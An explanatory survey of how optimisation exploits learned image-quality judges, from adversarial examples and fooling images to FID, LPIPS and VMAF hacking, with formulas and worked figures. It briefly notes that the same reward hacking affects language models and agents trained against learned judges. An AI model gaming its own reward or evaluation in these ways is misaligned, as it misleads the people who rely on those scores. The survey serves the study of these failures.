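# How image generators exploit learned judges of image quality: a history from adversarial examples to aesthetic reward models

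## Learned image judges and what counts as exploiting one

A learned judge is a trained neural network used to score something, such as an image, a text or the behaviour of a piece of software. Image judges estimate what a picture shows, how realistic it looks, how well it fits a caption or whether people will like it. A judge costs almost nothing per image and gives the same answer every time, while human raters are slower and less consistent. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues asked paid annotators to tell generated images from real ones. The results changed drastically once the annotators got feedback on their mistakes.

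When a program adjusts images to raise a learned judge's score, the images may get better, or they may score well for reasons unrelated to quality. The second outcome is exploitation of the judge, also known as reward hacking or overoptimisation. Image generators have a long record of it, and anyone can see what went wrong by looking at the images. The same problem affects language models and software agents, which developers now also train against learned judges.

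A neural network is in effect a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. An image enters as a grid of pixel values, each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last layer gives the answer. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on example images. The numbers at an inner layer are the image's features, and the space of all such lists is the network's feature space. Many scores use only these features, so a change to the image that doesn't affect the features doesn't affect the score, even if it looks ugly to a person. A computer can also calculate the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each input number rose slightly. Changing the image in the direction of the gradient is usually the fastest way to raise a score.

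### Where the images come from

Most of this history involves two families of generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. The generator is trained to maximise the discriminator's errors. The discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) is a learned judge, but it keeps learning, so a trick that fools it tends to stop working after a few more updates. GAN training can still fail when the generator collapses to a single image that the discriminator temporarily rates as highly realistic, as Salimans and colleagues describe.

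Diffusion models, which took their now standard form in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), need no judge for basic training. Training adds noise to real images in small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, though newer one-step generators do this in a single pass. Researchers use judges later, to compare finished models or fine-tune them.

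### Five kinds of judge

The first learned image judges were classifiers. The most important one here is Inception v3, which was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) describes how the network takes an image and returns 1,000 probabilities, one per class. Its designers built it to classify images, not to judge their quality, but a high probability for one class is weak evidence that the image shows something clear.

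Perceptual distances compare two images. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly because blur, for example, changes pixel values little but is immediately obvious to a viewer. Researchers therefore began to compare features from the inner layers of classifiers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) tested this approach against 484,000 human judgments, most of them about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. The features matched human judgments far better than older hand-written formulas did, even when the network had been trained on a quite different task. An untrained network with the same architecture did much worse.

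Set-level scores give one number for thousands of images, so they rate the generator rather than individual images. The two best-known, the Inception Score (IS) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), both use the Inception network.

Text-image matching arrived with CLIP, a network from OpenAI. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has one part that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. A batch of N true pairs gives N × N possible pairings, and training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two lists) for the N true pairings while lowering it for the N² − N false ones. That similarity then serves as a score for how well any image matches any text. CLIP also learned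 to read writing inside images.

Predictors of taste or preference are judges trained on data about what people like. An aesthetic predictor, such as LAION's, is a small model on top of CLIP features, trained on human ratings of attractiveness. A preference model is trained on people's choices between outputs, and developers use it as a reward in training. The idea is older than CLIP, since Zhang and colleagues already mention Talebi and Milanfar's network for image aesthetics, but CLIP made such predictors easy to build. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several in current use, including HPS and PickScore, along with judges of text-image alignment and one meant to cover both.

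### The two set-level formulas

Salimans and colleagues wanted a generator's images to be clear and its output varied. They put both wishes into one expression:

IS = exp( average over images x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

Here p(y|x) is the list of 1,000 class probabilities that Inception gives for image x. If the image shows one clear object, nearly all the probability is on one class. The average of these lists over the whole set of images is p(y), which is spread out if the set covers many classes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p(y|x) is from p(y). It is the sum of p(y|x) × log( p(y|x) / p(y) ) over all classes, and it is zero when the two lists are equal. The exponential only makes the values easier to compare.

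Suppose a set has 1,000 images, one for each class, and Inception classifies them all correctly with complete certainty. For each image, p(y|x) is 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere, while p(y) is 1/1,000 for every class. The only nonzero term in the sum is log(1 ÷ (1/1,000)) = log 1,000 ≈ 6.91. The average over images is therefore also log 1,000, and its exponential is 1,000. Barratt and Sharma prove that the maximum score is 1,000 and the minimum is 1. A set of identical blurs scores 1, and so does a set of 1,000 copies of one perfect dog image, because p(y|x) equals p(y) for every image in both sets. A set divided equally among ten classes and classified with certainty scores 10. One can read IS as the effective number of classes that the set clearly shows.

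The calculation does not compare generated images with real photographs. A generator that had memorised one picture per class would score 1,000, far more than real photographs do. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, measured 232 for 50,000 held-out photographs from the ImageNet validation set. Barratt and Sharma had earlier measured only about 63, averaging over ten batches of 5,000. The batching probably explains much of the gap. If their photographs were in class order, each batch held about 100 classes and could hardly score above 100.

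Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, objected to the missing comparison with real images and proposed FID to supply it. They take 2,048 features per image from a late layer of Inception and summarise each set of images by two things. The mean μ is the average feature list. The covariance Σ is a 2,048 × 2,048 table recording how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With subscript 1 for real images and 2 for generated ones,

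FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. The second compares the spreads; Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of the resulting table. A lower score is better, and zero means the two summaries match. Heusel and colleagues used only the mean and covariance for practical reasons, and treated the features as Gaussian (bell-shaped) because this adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two quantities. They used 50,000 generated images to estimate the mean and covariance.

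With a single feature the formula becomes simple. Writing σ for the standard deviation, the second term is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁σ₂, so the whole distance is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

Suppose the feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in real images, and mean 6 and standard deviation 1 in generated ones. The distance is 1 + 1 = 2, where the first 1 comes from the difference in means and the second from the generated images' lower variety. Suppose instead that the generator produces only the values 3 and 7, equally often. The mean is then 5 and the standard deviation 2, as in the real images, so the distance is zero even though the real values follow a smooth bell curve. The formula compares only mean and spread, so it doesn't measure any other difference between the distributions, or anything in the images that the Inception features don't capture.

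Heusel and colleagues tested FID by adding noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to photographs of faces. FID rose steadily with the damage, while IS often stayed flat or moved the wrong way. But they picked these distortions in advance and did not search for damage that FID would miss. A judge can do well on that kind of test and still fail badly once images are optimised to score well on it.

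### Telling exploitation from progress

Exploitation is an improvement in the judge's score without a matching improvement in what the score was meant to measure. Nobody can measure image quality directly, so applying this definition requires a second assessment, either by people or by a held-out judge that was not part of the optimisation. If the optimised score improves but the second assessment does not, that counts as exploitation. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which people must find the images worse. The broader definition also includes cases where the score improves but image quality stays the same.

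In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of a generator exploiting a learned judge. They trained the generator to reduce Fréchet distance in Inception's feature space. Between training steps 50,000 and 75,000, that distance, measured relative to real images, improved by 29.4%, while the same measure on CLIP features, which were not used in training, got 8.5% worse.

We can learn very little from the score a generator was trained to improve without a second measure of quality. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this by training the same one-step generator, which started with an FID of 3.31 and an IS of 255, in two ways. In the first run they trained it on Inception's Fréchet distance with small steps. FID fell to 0.81, IS rose to 295, and the images looked better to the researchers. In the second they deliberately over-optimised Inception-based scores with steps 100 times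 larger. FID fell to 2.09 and IS rose to 660, but the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. Both runs beat the starting model on both scores. The difference was visible in the images and in an average of relative Fréchet distances over six feature spaces, where real validation images score 1 and lower is better. That average went from 13.70 to 10.81 in the good run and to 50.66 in the bad one.

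As I read "matching rise" in the definition, even the good run was partly exploitation, because its FID fell by three quarters while the held-out CLIP distance fell by only about a tenth.

 Exploitation comes in degrees, and a score can outrun the improvement it reflects without the improvement being fake.

Held-out judges have limits too. Yang and colleagues think that none of their six feature spaces detect some visible flaws, so a held-out score that gets worse is stronger evidence than one that gets better. They therefore also ran a study in which 17 people cast 2,929 votes. Participants preferred real photographs to images from even the best-liked generator, although its FID of 0.77 was well below the photographs' own 1.68.

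### How pressure reaches a judge

Any process that favours high-scoring images can exploit the judge's errors. The most direct method uses the judge's gradient to adjust the pixels. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 adjustable numbers, and the method does not require the result to look like a photograph. Researchers make adversarial examples this way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines these as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that lead a network to a confident wrong answer.

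Gradients can also flow back through the judge into a generator. They may adjust the generator's hidden inputs, the numbers from which it makes one particular image, or its weights, which affect every image it makes. Either way, the generator limits which images can be produced, at least at first. Changing the weights can gradually remove that limit, as happened in the run with an IS of 660.

Reinforcement learning needs only the judge's scores, not its gradient. The generator makes several images for a prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a weakness of one common version, which rescales the scores within each prompt's set of images. When the scores are almost the same, rescaling magnifies tiny differences, and the generator learns from what may be noise in the judge.

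The slowest way to optimize a generator against a judge is for researchers to keep the models and settings that score well and drop the rest. Heusel and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced FID, stopping training once FID (or, for text, another distance) no longer fell. Yang and colleagues say the field has spent nearly a decade doing indirect "gradient descent" on FID. Each choice has little effect, but thousands of them add up, and training logs don't record them.

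### Recurring exploits

Five exploits come up again and again, whichever route the pressure takes:

- Noise exploit: an output with no recognisable content, or with added noise, that the judge scores highly.
- Cue substitution: a sign that the judge takes for the content, such as a written word in place of the object.
- Style inflation: a feature that goes with high ratings, such as saturated colour, pushed beyond what people like.
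- Loss of variety: outputs that converge on a few high-scoring images.
- Unpenalised defect: an error the judge does not register, which spreads because nothing in the score opposes it.

The boundaries are loose. In *GDRO* (2026), a generator rewarded for legible text learned to make the lettering dominate the picture, losing detail and neglecting the rest of the prompt. This is close to cue substitution, though the lettering was part of the requested image.

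### Timeline

- December 2013: *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports images that look ordinary to people and that classifiers get wrong.
- June 2014: Goodfellow and colleagues introduce GANs.
- June 2016: Salimans and colleagues propose the Inception Score.
- June 2017: Heusel and colleagues propose FID.
- January 2018: Zhang and colleagues test perceptual distances against human judgments.
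- June 2020: *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* appears.
- Early 2021: OpenAI releases CLIP.
- August 2025: *Pref-GRPO* documents a run in which the preference score HPSv2 keeps rising while the images collapse into over-saturation at around step 160.
- April 2026: Yang and colleagues train generators directly on Fréchet distance at scale.
- August 2026: Gao and colleagues name the resulting failure "Fréchet hacking" and try to counter it with a judge that keeps learning.

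## Optimising one image against a classifier

The simplest way to exploit a learned judge is to freeze its weights and change one image until the score rises. Researchers first did this to classifiers, whose score is the probability they assign to a class.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier give a label of their choice. Write x for the image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, r for the change and l for the chosen label. The problem is then to

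minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

where ‖r‖ is the size of the change and f(x + r) is the classifier's label for the changed image. An exact solution is hard to compute. They instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss for label l, which is low when that label gets a high probability.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) describes small changes to photographs that made AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, label them all "ostrich". The changed photographs looked the same to people. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, well under 1% of the brightness range. The paper reports finding such a change for every image tried, on every network studied.

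Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes computed to fool a network. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, about half the images still got the right label after so much noise was added that people could hardly read the digits. Changes about a sixteenth as large, computed for one particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero. Images made to fool one small network also caused an error rate of 20.3% in another with fewer units, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. A held-out judge can therefore share some of the errors of the judge it is meant to check.

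### One step of the fast gradient sign method

This search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

J is the loss that the classifier is trained to minimise, θ is the classifier's weights and y is the correct label. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓ J has one number for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number, +1 or −1, and ε sets how far every pixel value moves.

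Suppose three pixel values are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, their gradients are 0.3, −0.002 and 0.04, and ε is 0.007. The signs of the gradients are +1, −1 and +1, so the new values are 0.507, 0.193 and 0.807. The second value moves as far as the first, although its gradient is 150 times smaller. The method limits the change to each value but not the total change, so it helps to change every value by the full ε.

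For these three values, the loss should rise by only about 0.007 × (0.3 + 0.002 + 0.04) ≈ 0.002. But if all 196,608 values in a 256 × 256 colour image have gradients of size 0.01, the predicted rise is 0.007 × 0.01 × 196,608 ≈ 13.8, which is very large. Noise of the same strength is nearly harmless because its signs are random, so most of the contributions cancel and the loss typically changes by only about 0.03.

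The calculation assumes that the cost changes linearly over such short distances. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks are close enough to linear that this explains adversarial examples. But other researchers later pointed to non-robust features, which are fragile patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice.

In the best-known example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. (GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, is a predecessor of the network used to compute IS and FID.) It labelled the pattern of loss-gradient signs alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence. Adding 0.007 times that pattern to the photograph changed the label to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. The change to each pixel corresponds to the smallest brightness step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store, and people can't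 see it.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was designed for speed and does not find the smallest possible change. Taking several smaller steps under the same overall limit works better.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried two defences on MNIST. One type of network misclassified 89.4% of fast gradient sign examples with ε = 0.25. Including such examples in training cut this to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Averaging twelve separately trained networks hardly helped, with an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

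### Fooling images

Adversarial examples start from a photograph and stay close to it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped that restriction. Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the classifier's scores but not its gradient. It stores the highest-scoring image for each class. At each step it picks a stored image at random, mutates it and scores the result with the classifier. The new image replaces the stored image for any class where it scores higher.

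They used two encodings, or ways to describe an image to the algorithm. In the direct encoding, the image starts as random noise and each pixel mutates independently. The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One mutation can change the whole picture, and the images tend to be symmetrical and repetitive.

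| Classifier trained on | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, but got few. The ImageNet classifier's median confidence in the CPPN images was nevertheless about the same as in real photographs. Even the direct encoding, which failed for most ImageNet classes, produced noise that the classifier assigned to 45 of them with at least 99% confidence. The CPPN encoding could produce recognisable pictures when people replaced the classifier in the same kind of search, as visitors to the website PicBreeder had shown by repeatedly choosing the images they liked.

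The static from the direct encoding is a noise exploit, while many CPPN images are closer to cue substitution. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. Stitching separates baseballs from the other 999 classes, so the image doesn't need to contain a ball. Many images repeat a feature like this. When the researchers removed some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition had been raising the score.

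According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the researchers showed in their conference talk that the images still fooled a classifier when viewed through a phone camera. A different network was harder to fool. AlexNet gave only 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did. But when Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the average score of three networks, the images still reached at least 90% confidence in 231 classes. A second network catches many exploits as long as the images are not optimised against it too.

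They then tried to prevent this by retraining the networks with an extra class for fooling images. After 15 rounds on MNIST, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, yet evolution still found new ones that scored 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence in such images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures into the new class. It had learned to spot the style of CPPN images, which may not help against images made in other ways.

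These results prove that bad images with near-perfect scores exist, but not that a trained generator will find them. Even here, the outcome depended on which images the search could easily make, since changing pixels independently mostly failed to fool AlexNet, while CPPNs fooled it in a quarter as many generations. A generator trained on photographs starts from photograph-like images, which are very different from random noise. It may never reach these particular exploits, or it may find others that a pixel search would miss. Only experiments with generators can determine what they will find.

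### Feature visualisation

Other researchers ran the same optimisation to find out what networks had learned. Feature visualisation looks for the image that most strongly activates some part of a network, such as one neuron:

x* = arg max a(x)

Here a(x) is the neuron's output, or activation, for image x. The usual method, described in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), is to repeatedly move the image a small step along the gradient of a(x). If the result looks like dog fur, the neuron probably responds to dog fur.

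One could instead search a collection of photographs for those that strongly activate a neuron, but each photograph may contain several things that could cause the activation. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give the example of a neuron that responds to a lawn mower on grass. It is unclear from the photograph whether the grass matters. If an image built from scratch for that neuron also contains grass, the grass probably matters.

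Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009, and Simonyan and colleagues applied it to ImageNet classes in 2013. Simonyan's team penalised large pixel values and got images with recognisable dog faces and fox ears. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used the procedure with small changes as a third source of fooling images, reaching 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable pictures. Stronger regularisation (extra penalties or limits on the image) made the pictures more recognisable and lowered the confidence slightly. The same procedure thus produced images that fooled the classifier or helped explain it, depending on how much the researchers restricted the image.

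The technique became famous in June 2015 through *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and optimised the image for "banana". This worked poorly until they required the image to have some of the statistics of photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. Their visualisations of dumbbells included muscular arms, perhaps because the network had never seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. The arms are a harmless shortcut for a classifier, but a generator rewarded by that classifier could score higher by drawing them.

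They also started from ordinary photographs, chose a layer and amplified the activations already there. A standard way to do this is to maximise the sum of the squared activations. The gradient of a² is 2a, so the strongest activations get the strongest push. A cloud that slightly activates bird features becomes more bird-like, which activates those features more, until there is a detailed bird in the sky. Animals appeared everywhere because the network had trained mostly on animal pictures.

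Mordvintsev told Artnome (2018) that this had begun as an attempt to add detail to low-resolution images, and that the network added details he didn't expect. The team released the code as *DeepDream* two weeks after the blog post.

### Turning noise into pictures

Without restrictions, the optimised image is mostly fine static, in which values jump up and down from one pixel to the next. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) connect this static to adversarial examples. They say they don't fully understand it, but think much of it comes from layers that skip positions. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once, so the gradient tends to be uneven. In two dimensions and over several layers, this unevenness produces checkerboard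 patterns, which the optimisation copies into the image.

Frequency penalties reduce the static directly, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image a little after each step. Both methods also weaken real edges. A bilateral filter, which is designed to smooth an image while preserving its edges, weakens them somewhat less.

With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so the image has to score well under many small changes. A checkerboard that depends on exact alignment can lose its effect when the image moves by one pixel, whereas a picture of an ear still looks like an ear. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, size changes of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees, followed by another shift of up to 8 pixels. Artists working with CLIP later relied on random transformations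 too.

They also described the image as a sum of waves, scaled so that fine detail builds up more slowly. This improved the pictures considerably, but it is unclear whether the change leads to different solutions or only reaches the good ones faster.

Learned priors restrict the image most. In their 2016 work, Nguyen and colleagues stopped adjusting pixels and adjusted the input of a fixed image generator G:

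maximise a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The list of numbers y is the generator's input, or code, and the second term discourages extreme codes. The method also kept each number in the code within a range based on real images. The generator had learned to make photograph-like images, so many of the results looked almost real.

They report no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was, and they chose their settings by looking at the images.

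### Does the picture come from the network or the prior?

Each of these fixes adds information that did not come from the network under study. Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued that the rich patterns in fooling images came from the search method and were not needed to fool the classifier. They took pure noise and added one gradient step towards a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, this produced a fooling image in 75.3% of attempts. The essay *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) similarly describes regularisation as an interpretation made before anyone looks at the picture.

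Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their generator alone determined what the pictures looked like. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered images were cut into quarters and shuffled for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. Although the generator had learned from normal photographs, the visualisations of the altered classes came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurry, which showed that the classifier also shaped the picture.

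In the same work, however, the pictures got worse as the network under study became less like the one used to train the generator. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the greater depth of some networks might also explain this. Either way, a worse picture doesn't necessarily mean the network has learned worse features.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wanted to avoid learned priors but found that the older methods failed on modern networks, where fine static remained however many transformations they used. Their method treats the image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. They fix the strengths at the average for ImageNet photographs and optimise only the phases. Fine waves are weak in photographs, so static can't dominate the image. The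 average still comes from real images, but it contains much less information than a generator does.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested what people learn from such pictures. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated some part of GoogLeNet, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. With synthetic pictures made by Olah's method, they were right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With real photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster. The synthetic pictures therefore carry information about the network, but less than photographs found by a simple search through a collection. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of activation, which made the task easier than predicting activations in general.

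*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. The researchers added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from visualisations with 99.49% accuracy. It let the original signal through for photographs and switched to a different one for visualisations. The visualisation of one modified unit showed the Mona Lisa. Making this change to the whole last layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

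Their test of an unmodified network, GoogLeNet, is more relevant here. They made a visualisation for each class, fed it back into the network and compared the activations with those for real photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to cat photographs as a photograph of a pizza was. Similarity rose only in the last third. The visualisations were regularised, so even a legible image can get a high score from the classifier through activations that have little in common with those for a photograph.

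Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a function's highest and lowest values, and the inputs that produce them, generally aren't enough to predict its other values. For any neural network unit and any rule that predicts its activations from these extremes, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong on some image by at least half the full range. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. This is a worst-case result, so it does not contradict the 82% accuracy that Borowski's participants achieved on an actual network.

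Newer methods rely more on real images. *VITAL* (2025) aligns the optimised image with the statistics of real ones, and it beat earlier methods with CLIP as a held-out judge and in two human studies. Some researchers now use diffusion models as the prior and guide them with text prompts. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that turning images into prompts loses information, so a convincing picture may omit part of what the network responds to.

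## Attacks on image-quality scores, from perceptual distance to FID

Classifiers' high confidence in nonsense images is only indirect evidence about image-quality scores, because classifiers weren't designed to measure quality. Researchers have also attacked the scores themselves. Several of these scores use features from a classifier and inherit its errors.

### Distances between two images

The best-known learned distance between two images is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in their 2018 study of perceptual distances. Both images go through the same classifier. At several layers, the network gives a list of feature values for each position in the image. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies the differences by learned weights and adds up their squares:

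d(x, y) = sum over layers l of [ average over positions of ‖ w_l ⊙ ( f_l(x) − f_l(y) ) ‖² ]

Here f_l(x) is the scaled list at one position of layer l, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The weights w_l come from training on human judgments of similarity.

Suppose a layer has only two features, and their values at some position are (3, 4) in one image and (4, 3) in the other. The scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so with weights of 1 this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the values were (3, 4) and (6, 8), both scaled lists would be (0.6, 0.8) and the position would contribute nothing.

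LPIPS has a gradient with respect to the pixels, so the attacks used on classifiers can also be used on it. An attacker can limit the change to an image while increasing the distance, looking for two pictures that seem identical to people but are far apart in LPIPS. The attacker can also start from a different picture and reduce the distance. The second attack is more relevant to generators, because training a network with LPIPS as its loss also reduces the distance.

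*E-LPIPS* (2019) proposes a version that is meant to be harder to attack. It applies a random combination of simple geometric and colour changes, T, to both images before comparing them, and defines the distance as the average over all such combinations:

d_E(x, y) = average over T of d( T(x), T(y) )

Both images get the same T, because different shifts would make two identical pictures appear different. Applying T follows the same idea as the random shifts and rotations in feature visualisation. E-LPIPS also compares features from all the convolutional layers, whereas LPIPS uses only the last one at each resolution. It replaces max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, with average pooling.

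One evaluation takes about 10% longer than LPIPS, or 20% longer with gradients. Computing the full average would take many evaluations, but one random transformation per step is generally enough to train a network. An attacker could presumably do the same, so the randomness makes exploits harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

### VMAF and sharpened video

VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion) is Netflix's score for how good a processed video looks compared with the original. In *VMAF v1* (2026), Bampis, Li and colleagues call it a de facto standard in the video industry. Companies use it to compare codecs, the programs that compress video, so they have a commercial reason to raise their scores.

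VMAF is a learned judge but not a neural network. It computes a few hand-written features for each frame. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original video's information survives at four scales, the detail loss metric (DLM) estimates how much fine detail survives, and another feature measures motion. Netflix trained a support-vector regressor, a simpler kind of model, on viewers' ratings to turn these features into a score from 0 to 100. In the first version of VMAF, all the features use only brightness, so an error that affects only colour doesn't change the score.

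Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, noticed that VMAF reacts to contrast. They processed four videos with two standard tools: an unsharp mask, which strengthens edges, and histogram equalisation, which spreads out brightness values to increase contrast. They then compressed the videos and used a genetic algorithm to search for settings that raised VMAF while hardly lowering SSIM, an older hand-written measure of structural similarity.

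For a time-lapse of water and grass, equalisation raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. Sharpening raised VMAF for two other videos but not for the fourth, a crowd of runners. This is weak evidence of exploitation, because no viewers rated the results. Some people might also have preferred the higher-contrast version of the time-lapse, because the original had flat colours that usually need post-processing.

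### Why contrast raises VMAF

Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a Netflix memo, explains the effect. VIF models each small part of the processed image as the original multiplied by a gain g, plus noise. In simplified notation,

VIF = Σ log₂( 1 + g²S / (V + N) ) ÷ Σ log₂( 1 + S / N )

S is the strength of the local signal, V is the noise that processing added, and N is the noise in human vision. The sums run over all parts of the image. An identical copy has g = 1 and V = 0, so its VIF is 1. Compression usually lowers g below 1, and extra contrast raises it above 1.

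For a single part with S = 3 and N = 1, the lower sum is log₂ 4 = 2. If compression gives g = 0.8 and V = 0.5, the upper sum is log₂ 2.28 ≈ 1.19 and VIF is about 0.59. Multiplying the original by 1.5 instead gives g = 1.5 and V = 0. The upper sum is then log₂ 7.75 ≈ 2.95 and VIF is about 1.48, well above the value of 1 for a perfect copy.

DLM can be exploited in a similar way. It normally limits each piece of detail to its strength in the original, so extra detail doesn't raise the score. But when the balance between horizontal and vertical detail stays almost the same, which suggests a contrast enhancement, DLM counts the full, stronger detail. Both features therefore reward enhancement by design. Li says that enhancement can improve a picture, but that VMAF tends to overestimate quality when people overdo it.

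Google had meanwhile added a mode to libaom, an encoder for the AV1 video format, that processes frames to raise VMAF before compressing them. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) cites a paper on this approach, in which the encoder needed 37.91% fewer bits for the same VMAF with preprocessing. Optimising only the compression reduced the bits needed by 4.69%, so most of the apparent gain came from changing the picture rather than compressing it better.

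Netflix's answer was a variant called VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain". It caps g at 1 in VIF and stops DLM from counting more detail than the original had. Li tested both versions on the first frame of a standard test video, without the usual cut-off at 100:

| Frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
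| Compressed with libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with libaom's VMAF mode | 104.8 | 87.7 |

NEG reverses the ranking of the two compressed frames. On two sets of compressed videos rated by viewers, its scores agreed with the ratings about as well as the original version's did, although they were usually 1 to 3 points lower than the original's. Netflix recommends NEG for comparing codecs and kept the original for measuring compression and enhancement together.

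### What viewers thought

In a 2021 study, Siniukov and colleagues tested more kinds of processing on 618 videos, using a genetic algorithm to choose the settings. They also optimised the weights of a small image filter by raising each weight slightly, recalculating VMAF and using the differences as an approximate gradient. An attacker can therefore use this method even when the judge doesn't supply a gradient.

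The most effective method was a form of histogram equalisation that works on small regions and limits the added contrast. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%. These figures compare uncompressed videos, whose scores start near 100, so the figures are again calculated without the cut-off. The gains also remained after compression at several bitrates. The researchers found that the picture looked worse in most cases where VMAF rose by more than 50.

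They then showed 114 people pairs of images from six videos, each in the original and five processed versions. People chose the original over a processed version in 58.3% of direct comparisons, although processing had raised VMAF by 46% on average. The researchers conclude that the versions were mostly hard to tell apart. The large rise in score brought no matching rise in quality, but a preference so close to half doesn't show that the processing did much damage.

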